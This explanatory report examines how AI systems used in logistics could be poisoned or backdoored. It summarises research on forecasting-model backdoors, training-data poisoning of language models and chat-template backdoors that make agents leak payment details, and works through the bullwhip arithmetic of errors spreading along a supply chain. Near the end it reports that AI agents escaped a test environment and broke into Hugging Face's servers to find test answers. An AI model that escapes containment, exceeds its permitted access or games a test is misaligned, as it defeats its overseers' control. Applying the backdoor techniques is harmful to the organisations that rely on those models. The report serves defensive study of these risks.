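Researchers have planted backdoors in real forecasting models, though not in logistics ones. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked multivariate forecasting models, which predict several related series together. In logistics, these series could be the demand for a pump at several depots. Three of the five datasets covered road traffic in California, and the other two covered weather and electricity equipment. The models used the last 12 readings of each series to predict the next 12.

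The researchers first trained a clean model and looked for the moments it predicted worst, because those had proved the easiest to poison. Before each chosen moment they altered four readings to form a trigger. After it they replaced seven readings with the pattern they wanted the model to predict. They then alternated between training a stand-in model on the altered data and improving the triggers. In simplified form:

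attacker: choose g to minimise the distance between f(triggered history, θ*) and the target pattern

victim: θ* = the θ that minimises the forecasting error on the poisoned dataset

Here g is the trigger, f is the forecasting model and θ represents its parameters. To make the changes hard to notice, Lin and colleagues limited the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations of the data and the target pattern to 0.4.

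They poisoned 3% of the moments in 30% of the series. The 3% understates the change because each chosen moment comes with 11 altered readings. If the altered stretches didn't overlap, they would cover a third of the timeline in those series, or about a tenth of all readings.

The table gives Lin and colleagues' average results for three forecasting models, in each dataset's own units. The "normal error" is how far the forecast is from the truth when no trigger is present.

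| Dataset | Normal error, clean training | Normal error, poisoned training | Distance from attacker's pattern, clean training | Distance from attacker's pattern, poisoned training and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
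| Electricity (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

Without the trigger, poisoning raised forecast error by at most about 6%, and on three datasets the poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones, probably because of differences between training runs. A buyer therefore could not have identified the poisoned models by their accuracy. With the trigger, the forecasts moved 44% to 84% closer to the attacker's pattern. On four of the five datasets, they matched that pattern almost as closely as they normally matched the actual values.

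The comparison is imperfect because Lin and colleagues measured the clean models' distance from the pattern on data without the trigger, so the two right-hand columns differ in both the model and the input. They also didn't report how far the triggered forecasts were from the actual values, which is what would matter to a planner.

The harm might be small for an item with steady demand. If weekly demand for pumps has a standard deviation of two, a pattern limited to 0.4 standard deviations can differ from recent demand by at most 0.8 pumps a week, or about six pumps over seven weeks. That is well within the reserve of 40. The same limit would allow a much larger error for an item with big seasonal swings, such as heating fuel.

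For this attack, the attacker must alter the training data and later place the trigger in the live data. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Lin and colleagues designed their triggers on one model, FEDformer, and the triggers also worked on the other two.

Later researchers have relaxed some of these limits. If each reading covers a week, BackTime's 12-step forecast is shorter than the pump's 26-week lead time, but *BadTime* (2025) extends the attack to forecasts of 720 steps. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the false pattern to appear at a fixed position relative to the trigger. An investigator who looked only at the data just before a bad forecast might miss the cause.

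### What 250 documents can do to a language model

Language models learn from far more data than any forecasting model, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

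Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words and word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier research, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

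Getting 250 documents into a training set seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes another method, in which an attacker gains control of a place that hosts part of a large dataset and can then insert poisoned material at any time.

But the planted behaviour was gibberish, which a logistics officer would notice. It could make a chatbot unusable at a bad moment, but it would not send ammunition to the wrong place without anyone noticing. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action would need more documents, or whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched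 the model's language from English to German, and continued training on clean data gradually weakened it.

The team also tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. This is closer to what a logistics agency might do. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. An agency therefore can't assume that a large archive of genuine documents will dilute a few hundred false ones.

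An attacker could not necessarily corrupt a forecasting model with 250 false deliveries. In the pump example, the effect depends on the share of false records, because every genuine delivery pulls the average back towards 26 weeks. Clean documents probably don't dilute a backdoor in this way, because they never contain the trigger and so don't contradict the planted behaviour. A rare trigger in procurement data might also avoid dilution, but Souly and colleagues studied only text.

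### When yesterday's records become training data

An attacker may be able to corrupt training data by falsifying operational records, without entering a separate training database. Mohr expects military logistics models to learn from records of past operations, as DLA's lead-time model already does. If nobody removes a false delivery date from those records, the next round of training will use it as if it were correct.

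The further back the training data goes, the longer the damage lasts. If DLA always trains on the last ten years of data, a false delivery record can influence its estimates for ten years. Training on only the last two years would remove the record after two years, but the record would have about five times the weight until then because there would be a fifth as much data.

Some models continue training while in use. In the simulated supermarket, three weeks of false sales changed both the current order and what the model had learned about demand. A chatbot that learns from its users has a similar weakness. Hershkovitz cites Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot whose behaviour users changed very quickly by talking to it.

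A false input can also corrupt the training data indirectly, by causing a bad decision that produces misleading records. In the earlier example, a false stock count left the Army without pumps for 11 weeks. If the database counts only pumps issued, it shows no demand for those weeks. Average recorded demand for the year falls from 10 pumps a week to about 7.9, and a model retrained on that year would lower the reorder point from 300 to about 245. The Army would then run out again for about a week and a half, even if someone had already corrected the stock count. A database that also recorded unfilled requests would prevent the second shortage.

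This part of the danger has been inferred more than measured. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues retrained a model on records that its own decisions had helped create. Such an experiment would show whether clean records gradually correct the error or bad decisions keep renewing it.

### Changing the model's weights

The most direct way to tamper with a model is to change its weights. Suppose a simple model forecasts weekly demand by multiplying the recent average by a weight of 1. Changing the weight to 0.8 would lower the pump forecast from ten a week to eight and the reorder point from 300 to 248. The Army would then be out of pumps for just over a week.

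To alter a model directly, an attacker needs permission to change the model file, or a way to replace it before the victim installs it. A large neural network has no single weight for one item, such as pumps, so the attacker would normally have to train the altered behaviour into it. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats direct changes to parameters as a separate attack and describes corruption of the data stream as more realistic.

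According to the same paper, small changes could matter in reinforcement learning because some programs plan ahead using a learned model of how their surroundings respond, and a slight error in that model can build up over a long plan. If a stock-control program overestimates deliveries by half a pump a week, its forecast of deliveries over 26 weeks will be 13 pumps too high.

A victim may also install the altered weights without any break-in. Many developers start with a model someone else has trained, because this is cheaper than training one from scratch. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes how a poisoned starting model can corrupt the model a developer builds from it. This can happen even when the developer's own data is clean.

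### A compromised partner in the simulator

Reinforcement learning often needs other participants in the simulator, such as opponents or partners, and developers can download programs to fill those roles. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that a downloaded participant can plant a backdoor in the program training alongside it. The attacker's program only takes actions that the rules allow and observes the results, whereas many earlier attacks needed access to the victim program's observations or rewards.

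The attacker's agent usually plays to win, but occasionally it performs a particular sequence of moves, the trigger, and checks whether the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants. If so, the agent starts losing on purpose, which raises the victim's score. After enough repetitions, the victim learns to respond to the trigger this way. Any later opponent who knows the trigger can then use it to make the victim play badly.

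With triggers in about 3% of the training, the victim gave the planted response in over 90% of cases at best, and its average score fell by more than 80%. Because the 90% figure is a peak, an attacker should not expect to match it.

In logistics, the downloaded program might play a supplier during training and offer unusually good terms whenever the buying program orders too much after two small, early shipments. Once the buying program was in use, a real supplier who knew this could send two such shipments and receive an excessive order. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a case. Their main attack relies on a contest in which one side can reward the other by losing, and a simulated supplier would need a similar influence over the buyer's score. The real supplier would also need to be able to reproduce the trigger.

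### Altered templates around an intact model

A language model comes with other files that affect its answers, including the chat template, a small program that combines the operator's instructions and the user's message into a single text before the model processes it. The template can also insert additional instructions, although people tend to think of it as formatting.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026) altered the chat templates of 18 downloadable models and left the weights unchanged. When a user asked for a precise answer, which was the trigger, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. Accuracy on simple factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, or with the trigger and a clean template, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average.

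The wrong answers were believable. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, one model's answer was doctor instead of priest. A false lead time could look just as reasonable, although the researchers tested general knowledge, not supply data.

Fogel and colleagues also tested agents on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. When the trigger was present, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 61% of runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without it, the rate was never above 0.8%. Qwen's lower rate is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because the model often failed by running out of space for its reasoning.

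In a smaller demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. The attack was triggered when a payment form appeared, so an ordinary purchase was enough to set it off. In logistics, an attacker could presumably use the pump's stock number as the trigger. The model would answer correctly about every other part, and an agency that tested it on a sample of parts might never ask about the pump.

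For this attack, an attacker only needs to publish an altered copy of a popular model and have the victim download it. Developers often release only full-size models, and volunteers make the smaller versions that many organisations run. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the format that Fogel and colleagues studied, and their altered files passed its automated security scans. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also inserts an instruction through the template and needs no training.

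A customer who uses a model on its developer's own servers doesn't download the template, so an attacker can't use this route. But the customer still runs some of its own software to prepare the questions and process the answers. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered software of this kind and one of its configuration files, and tested the combination with 15 models, some downloaded and some reached over the internet. The hidden behaviour started only when both files contained matching values, so an inspector who examined only one file might not recognise the danger.

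This attack changes the answer after the model has produced it. In a logistics system, the model could correctly calculate a reorder point of 300 pumps while the planner's screen showed 120. Arif and colleagues tested whether the hidden behaviour switched on when it should, whether it changed the output and how much it slowed the system. They didn't test whether it led anyone to make a worse decision.

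Their attack also needs more access than the template attack. Someone has to get the victim to install the altered files and also supply a secret key on the computer where the software runs. An employee or contractor who sets up the system could do that much more easily than a stranger who uploads a file to a public website.

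## How does a small error grow into a large loss?

An organisation that orders the wrong amount also misleads its suppliers, who take the unusual order for a change in demand and adjust their own orders. This is the bullwhip effect from the pump example, and it happens even without an attacker. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, traces the name to executives at Procter & Gamble, who noticed that demand for Pampers nappies was fairly constant while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more. A false record can start the same process, and automated ordering can carry it through several companies before anyone checks the orders.

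### One false sale and four firms

Suppose a shop sells exactly 500 units of a product every week. It buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a distributor, which buys from a factory. Each firm sees only the orders it receives. Every week it multiplies its average demand by the lead time of two weeks to set a target for its stock on hand and on order:

target = 2 × average demand over the last five weeks

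order = this week's demand + change in the target since last week

Now someone adds a false sale of 100 units to the shop's records, and the software deducts those units from the recorded stock. The shop orders 100 extra units to replace them. The false sale also raises the five-week average by 20 and the target by 40, so the shop orders another 40. The extra order is:

100 × (1 + 2/5) = 140

The wholesaler treats the extra 140 units as real demand and multiplies them by 1.4 again, which gives 196. The distributor orders 274 extra units, and the factory schedules 384. If all four firms update their orders in the same week, one false sale of 100 units raises production by 384 units that week.

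Five weeks later, the false sale drops out of the shop's average. The target falls by 40, so the shop orders 40 fewer units than usual. This cut also grows on its way to the factory, and smaller swings follow every five weeks.

| Firm | Change in order, week of the false sale | Five weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | +140 | −40 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | +196 | −112 | +16 |
| Distributor | +274 | −235 | +67 |
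| Factory | +384 | −439 | +188 |

The factory therefore makes 884 units in one week and 61 units five weeks later, although customers bought 500 units in both weeks. By the time orders settle, each firm has ordered 100 extra units in total. Only the shop has a surplus, because the other firms have passed their extra units on. The shop's records list those 100 units as sold, so the surplus stays hidden until someone counts the stock.

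The swings do more damage than the surplus. At first the four firms together have 384 extra units in stock or on order. After the big cut, the factory's own stock position is 94 units below normal, so it would struggle to meet a real surge in demand. Hiding a real sale of 100 units would cause the opposite changes. The factory would first cut production to 116 units, and the shop would end up with 100 fewer units than its records show.

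### What would break the chain

The ordering rule comes from Chen and colleagues, who assume that a firm can return excess stock at no cost. The example doesn't need this assumption because the shop sells 500 units a week, so the factory can cut production by 439 units and still make some. If the shop sold only 100 units a week, the factory would have to make nothing for four weeks. Chen and colleagues report that free returns made little difference to the variability in their simulations, but four idle weeks could matter a great deal to a small manufacturer.

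The example also assumes that every firm can fill every order and that nobody questions a sudden jump. The rule is realistic, though. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2020) describes order-up-to targets and moving averages as common features of commercial planning software.

If each firm kept its target fixed, it would order only what its customers ordered, and the extra 100 units would reach the factory without growing. But a fixed target would be wrong as soon as real demand changed. As a compromise, firms could average over ten weeks instead of five, which would reduce the factory's extra production from 384 units to 207. Halving the lead time to one week would have the same effect.

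The firms could also share the shop's sales figures. Each firm would then base its target on those sales instead of on its customer's inflated orders, and the factory's extra production would fall to 260. Chen and colleagues derive a similar result for ordinary random demand. If L is the lead time and p is the number of weeks in the average, one firm increases the variance of orders by a factor of at least:

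1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In the example, the factor is 2.12 for one firm and at least 20 for four firms in a row. Sharing sales figures lowers the four-firm factor to 9.3, but it also sends the shop's false sale directly to every firm, so none of them has independent data that might contradict it.

A false delivery date can cause a bigger swing in orders than a false sale. Michna and colleagues study firms that estimate lead time by averaging past deliveries. Suppose the shop averages its last four deliveries, and someone makes one of them look four weeks slower than it was. The estimated lead time rises by one week, which adds 500 units to the target and doubles the shop's order. The factory would produce 1,372 extra units. Averaging over more deliveries reduces the effect, so DLA's ten years of procurement history should offer some protection against a single false date.

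Real companies amplify orders less consistently than the example suggests. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* covers 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. About two thirds showed the effect, and the average increase was 15.8% of demand variability. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (2007), found the effect in wholesale industries but generally not in retail or most manufacturing. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth out the swings.

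However, totals for a company or an industry can hide swings in single products, and an attacker may care about only one product. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 162 car models and found the effect in 99% of them. On average, production was 2.2 times as variable as sales. The worked example is therefore a plausible bad case for one product, but a poor estimate for a typical company.

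### The Beer Game with AI players

The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, tests how people handle this problem. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much beer to order, without talking to each other, and only the retailer sees customers' demand. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. The study can show how errors spread, but it had no adversary, so it can't show how well an attack would work.

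Each case of beer in storage cost a player 0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer cost 1.00. Shipments took two weeks. Customers ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times to see whether the same agents made similar decisions under identical conditions.

The comparison group was more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played the same kind of game in teams. The best set-up, which used a budget cap and gave every agent the current customer demand, had an average cost 80% lower than the student teams. The model is Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the detailed results.

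The 80% figure depends heavily on a few student teams with high costs. Twelve teams played the 20-week version, and the researchers excluded one whose cost of 208,920 was far out of line. The other 11 had an average cost of 3,207 but a median of only 1,735. The best AI set-up had a cost of 652, about 62% below the median and only 6% below the best student team. GPT-5 mini without extra help had a cost of 2,142, a third below the students' average but above their median.

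Two older models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed in a more basic way, violating the ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Ordinary order software could reject many invalid orders automatically, so a valid order for far too much beer is probably more dangerous.

### Different results from identical games

The table shows total costs over 30 identical games of 25 weeks. The budget-cap values for average and highest cost are approximate, calculated from the percentage reductions that Long and colleagues report.

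| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with budget cap | 1,240 | 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B trained on costs across the chain | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A company that tested GPT-5 mini once might see a cost of 3,000 and approve the model, then pay almost three times as much under the same conditions. Costs varied even more among the student teams, with a standard deviation of roughly 90% of the average in the 20-week game, though this compares different teams rather than one team playing repeatedly.

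The agents' orders varied little at the retailer and much more at the distributor and factory. They also became less consistent as the game went on, because early differences changed the stock levels that later decisions depended on. This effect, which Long and colleagues call agent bullwhip, persisted when customers ordered exactly four cases every week, so the agents were creating the variation themselves.

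The paper also gives a mathematical lower bound for a simplified chain in which firms can place negative orders. Suppose random decisions at the retailer move its stock target with variance σ². Firm k, counting the retailer as firm 1, then has orders with a variance of at least:

2σ² × Γ^(k−1), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand in the target, and λ is the weight the forecast gives the latest week. With θ = 2 and λ = 1/3 (roughly equivalent to a five-week average), Γ is about 2.87. A standard deviation of 10 cases in the retailer's target would cause a standard deviation of at least 69 cases in the factory's orders, even if customers' demand never changed.

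*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its language-model agents also produced a bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's. Both studies found that AI agents can amplify orders, and they differ mainly in their conclusions about how reliable the agents are.

Giving agents more independence doesn't necessarily increase costs. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) scored how independently agents worked in a simulated Beer Game and found only a weak relationship between that score and cost. More independence helped firms closer to the factory and harmed those closer to the customer.

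### Budget caps and further training

Long and colleagues first gave each agent a fixed budget, which its orders couldn't exceed. This reduced average cost in the 20-week game by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. In the longer game, capping total spending at twice total customer demand reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The cap worked by preventing agents from placing huge orders after they ran out of stock.

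A similar cap might not stop the false sale in the worked example. Total demand over 25 weeks is 12,500 units, so the limit would be twice that, or 25,000 units, and one week of 884 units is a small fraction of it. A spending cap also would not prevent orders that are too small.

The researchers then trained Qwen further on simulated games with random demand. They used group relative policy optimisation, which compares the costs of a group of games and makes the decisions from the cheaper games more likely. This training reduced Qwen's average cost by 40%, and no order in the final test reached 100 cases. Adding a budget cap afterwards brought little further improvement.

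Training worked only when the agents learned from costs across the whole chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the agents did worse than the untrained model. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017) had described an extreme form of this problem, in which only the retailer pays for shortages, so the other three firms can minimise their own costs by ordering nothing.

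Such training is harder to use in practice because separate companies may not want to share their costs. The training data also contained no falsified records. An agent that has learned not to overreact to a real surge might respond less to a false one, but Long and colleagues didn't test this.

### One model at many sites

When 100 depots plan separately, some order too much while others order too little, and the errors partly cancel out. Suppose the standard deviation of each depot's forecast error is 10 pumps. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is:

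10 × √100 = 100 pumps

If one model makes the same error everywhere, nothing cancels out:

10 × 100 = 1,000 pumps

A central reserve of 200 pumps would usually cover the independent errors but would be far too small for a shared error. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of any two depots would raise the standard deviation of the total to about 330 pumps. DLA's lead-time model changed 165,000 estimates, so a single error in it could affect many of them at once.

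Asking a model the same question several times may not catch its mistakes. When Long and colleagues used the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order, the variation between games and the extreme orders remained. They attribute this to flaws in how the model plans, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or failing to account for beer already on its way.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always made the same mistake would produce the same orders in every game. The paper's other explanation, that voting leaves some randomness in each decision and the chain amplifies it, seems more convincing. Either way, another copy of the same model is a weak check. Long and colleagues didn't test whether several different models would catch each other's errors.

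The paper's most successful method trains one shared model and uses copies of it in all four roles. If an attacker planted a backdoor in that model, every firm in the chain would have it. But one shared model is easier to repair than 100 local models, because an organisation would have to find and correct the faulty local ones separately.

### When orders move faster than corrections

Without review, the number of wrong orders depends on how quickly the system works and how long the error goes unnoticed. At DLA's rate of about 10,000 automated orders a day, a false record that affected 1% of them for 30 days would cause:

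10,000 × 1% × 30 = 3,000 wrong orders

If suppliers accepted cancellations for three days, DLA could cancel the latest 300. It would have to accept, return or redirect the other 2,700.

Even a quick correction can cause trouble further up the chain. In the worked example, suppose the shop discovers the false sale after one week and corrects its records. It now has too much stock on order, so it orders 140 fewer units than usual. The wholesaler doesn't know why and sees demand fall from 640 units to 360. When the change reaches the factory, production falls from 884 units one week to 116 the next. The shop avoids the lasting surplus, but to prevent the swing it would have to cancel the original order before its suppliers reacted.

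Once goods have left, correcting an error may take longer than the original delivery. Suppose pumps meant for a base in the Pacific are shipped to Europe by mistake, and the voyage to either place takes 25 days. If the voyage from Europe to the base takes another 40 days, the pumps arrive 40 days late. An aircraft could deliver them sooner, at a much higher cost, if one is available. Food or medicine may expire on the way and no longer be worth redirecting.

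The Beer Game leaves out most of this harm. In the game, customers wait for late beer, every order eventually arrives, and a missing case costs only twice as much per week as an unsold one. Its results probably understate losses for goods that spoil and for supplies that are useless once the operation they were ordered for is over.

### Parts with no substitute

A shortage does the most harm when nothing can replace the missing item. In the earlier shop example, a forecast that was 10% too low reduced expected profit by only 2% to 3%. But a Bradley without a hydraulic pump stays in the workshop even if every other part is available.

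Suppose a repair needs 20 different parts, and each is in stock 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 will be available in about 82% of cases:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If a false record reduces the availability of one part to 50%, the chance that all 20 parts for the repair are available falls to about 41%. An attacker could therefore halve the number of repairs that finish on time by corrupting the records for one cheap part, while average availability across the 20 parts would fall only from 99% to about 97%. Mechanics can reduce the delays by taking the missing part from a vehicle that is already waiting for something else, but this takes extra labour and works only while such vehicles are available.

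### How reserves and delays absorb errors

Most small errors never cause shortages because organisations keep spare stock. The reserve of 40 pumps in the running example covers four weeks of demand. If someone inflates the recorded stock by 30 pumps, the Army orders three weeks late and uses most of the reserve, but it doesn't run out. The earlier false count was 150 pumps too high and did cause a shortage.

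Small errors can still add up. If someone adds five false pumps to the record every month, the error reaches 40 after eight months. A stock count every three months would find the error at about 15 pumps, but an annual count would come too late.

Stock held close to its users is another safeguard. A mechanic can take a pump from the shelf even if a central database shows none, and may notice an empty shelf where the database shows ten. Factories also absorb some errors, because sudden changes in output are expensive. In the car study, manufacturers smoothed production by at least 5% for 75% of the models, although almost all of those models still showed a bullwhip effect.

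A long lead time helps with some errors and makes others worse. If the Army orders too many pumps, it may have months to cancel before the factory makes them. If it fails to order and discovers this ten weeks later, the pumps will arrive ten weeks late, however good the correction is. Long lead times also make the ordering rule more sensitive. With a lead time of 26 weeks and a five-week average, a false demand for 20 pumps would add 124 to the order:

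20 × (1 + 26/5) = 124

With a 52-week average, it would add only 30. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using more past data when lead times are long.

The reserve may also depend on data that an attacker can alter. Chen and colleagues use a standard formula in which the reserve is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of demand. If false records make demand look half as variable as it is, the software will cut the reserve from 40 pumps to 20. The stock-count error of 30 pumps, which the full reserve would have covered, would then leave the Army without pumps for a week.

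## Has anyone attacked a logistics AI system, and who would?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversary changing a logistics decision by corrupting an AI model or its data. Some events come close. Hackers have shut down shipping companies, false satellite signals have given ships false positions, and criminals have hidden malware in files that look like AI models. But in each case, either the attackers did not tamper with a model's decisions or nobody has shown that a decision changed.

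People have attacked AI in other fields. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. *Data poisoning*, an overview by the security company Vectra AI, lists at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late 2017 and early 2018. Hershkovitz presents four prominent "real-world" poisoning cases, but two are researchers' demonstrations and none involves logistics.

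One of the other two is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to it in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz concludes that the network poisoned the training data of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The links show that a state-linked group put false material where AI developers are likely to collect it, but not how much it affected any model. A spare-parts forecasting model isn't trained on news sites, though a chatbot that advises a supply officer might have been.

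### Why the lack of a known case is weak evidence

An attack that corrupts a company's forecast becomes public only if someone notices the bad decision, traces it to a deliberate change and publishes the finding. The company sees a shortage, which could have many innocent causes, whereas a company hit by ransomware usually knows the same day because its computers stop working and someone demands money.

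Suppose that each successful attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. If there have been ten, the chance that the public knows of none is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The lack of a known case is therefore very weak evidence against a handful of successful attacks. It is better evidence against a large number, because with 100 attacks the chance that none became known would fall to about 0.6%. The 5% chance of any one attack becoming known is invented, and the true figure could be lower for armed forces, which can classify what they find.

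Companies have reasons to keep quiet too. Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* reports that many thefts probably go unreported because companies fear damage to their reputation or higher insurance premiums. No one seems to be counting poisoning attacks, either. Vectra AI checked several large surveys, including the World Economic Forum's 2026 cybersecurity outlook and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and found no figure for how often they happen.

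None of this is evidence that secret attacks have taken place. Armed forces have only recently begun to rely on logistics AI, and attackers may have found that easier methods work well enough.

### Attacks that stopped logistics without touching a model

The best-known example is NotPetya, destructive malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to rebuild much of its computer network and put its losses at $200 million to $300 million. Maersk was probably not the target. NotPetya shows that a state's cyberattack can cripple a global carrier, but it did so by disabling the computers staff needed for planning, not by misleading them into making bad plans.

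Two recent attacks followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and neither required the attackers to influence a forecast. MundoMarítimo's *Ciberataques a CEVA Logistics y Uber Freight elevan alerta sobre vulnerabilidad* describes a July 2026 attack on CEVA Logistics that disrupted eight European warehouses. Customers reported late shipments and possible cancellations, though CEVA said its global systems were unaffected. IO+'s *Cyberattacks on food logistics* (2026) describes an attack on refrigeration systems at more than 150 French supermarkets, which spoiled large amounts of food.

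Cargo theft is closer to the danger in question. Fox News' *Major US shipping platform left customer data wide open to hackers* reports that organised criminals have used hacked logistics platforms to redirect shipments. Criminals therefore already change logistics records to steal goods, although the report doesn't involve an AI model. It also describes Bluvoyix, a freight platform used by hundreds of companies, where a researcher found that anyone on the internet could create an administrator account. This shows how easily a criminal could have got in, but it isn't evidence that one did. The platform's owner has fixed the flaws.

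### False positions at sea

Interference with satellite navigation is the clearest real example of false data reaching logistics systems. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime-data company Windward counted roughly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. Anyone who estimated arrival times from those ships' broadcasts was using bad data. Similar interference has continued in 2026.

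Most of this interference is probably aimed at drones and missiles, with merchant ships affected because they use the same signals. The interference shows that hostile false positions can reach commercial software on a large scale, but not that the people responsible wanted to disrupt a port's schedule. The evidence would be more relevant if a port had published a record of its software reassigning a ship's berth because of a false position.

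### Malicious files in model repositories

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported that the top trending repository on Hugging Face contained malware. Vectra AI reports that the repository recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The repository's loading program installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Another company, JFrog, counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025.

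These files attacked the computers that loaded them and didn't corrupt any forecasts, so they are poor evidence that criminals are tampering with models' behaviour. But the download count, if it is even roughly right, suggests that users will install an unfamiliar model very quickly, as the altered-template attack described earlier would require. Stolen passwords could also give a thief access to the records a company uses to train its own models.

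Owen-Jackson's *How cyber criminals are compromising AI software supply chains* describes NullBulge, a group that claims to oppose AI and has planted malicious code in public repositories, possibly to poison training data. This is evidence that someone outside a laboratory has intended to poison AI systems, but it doesn't show that a logistics decision was corrupted.

Claims about such incidents need careful reading. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed online stores of software packages and 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. Outsiders could write to 70% of the stores. The company describes its case study as based on a real-world poisoning attack, but Vectra AI notes that MITRE's catalogue lists the case as an exercise.

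### Was a model on Hugging Face altered in July 2026?

Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered a popular model could reach every organisation that downloaded it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the site's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) established that the agents ran on its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents had escaped from their test environment and were looking for the answers to the test.

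Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The dataset let the agents run their code on Hugging Face's computers. This wasn't data poisoning, because no model learned from the dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

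The published evidence suggests that the agents did not alter any hosted model. In its first statement, on July 16, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software packages were clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed timeline based on about 17,600 recovered actions. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other public models or datasets were affected.

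This is good evidence, but not proof, because the investigators could examine only the actions they recovered. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not show that the agents were unable to write one. Still, the agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to change somebody's model. An intruder who did want to change one would have been worryingly well placed to do so.

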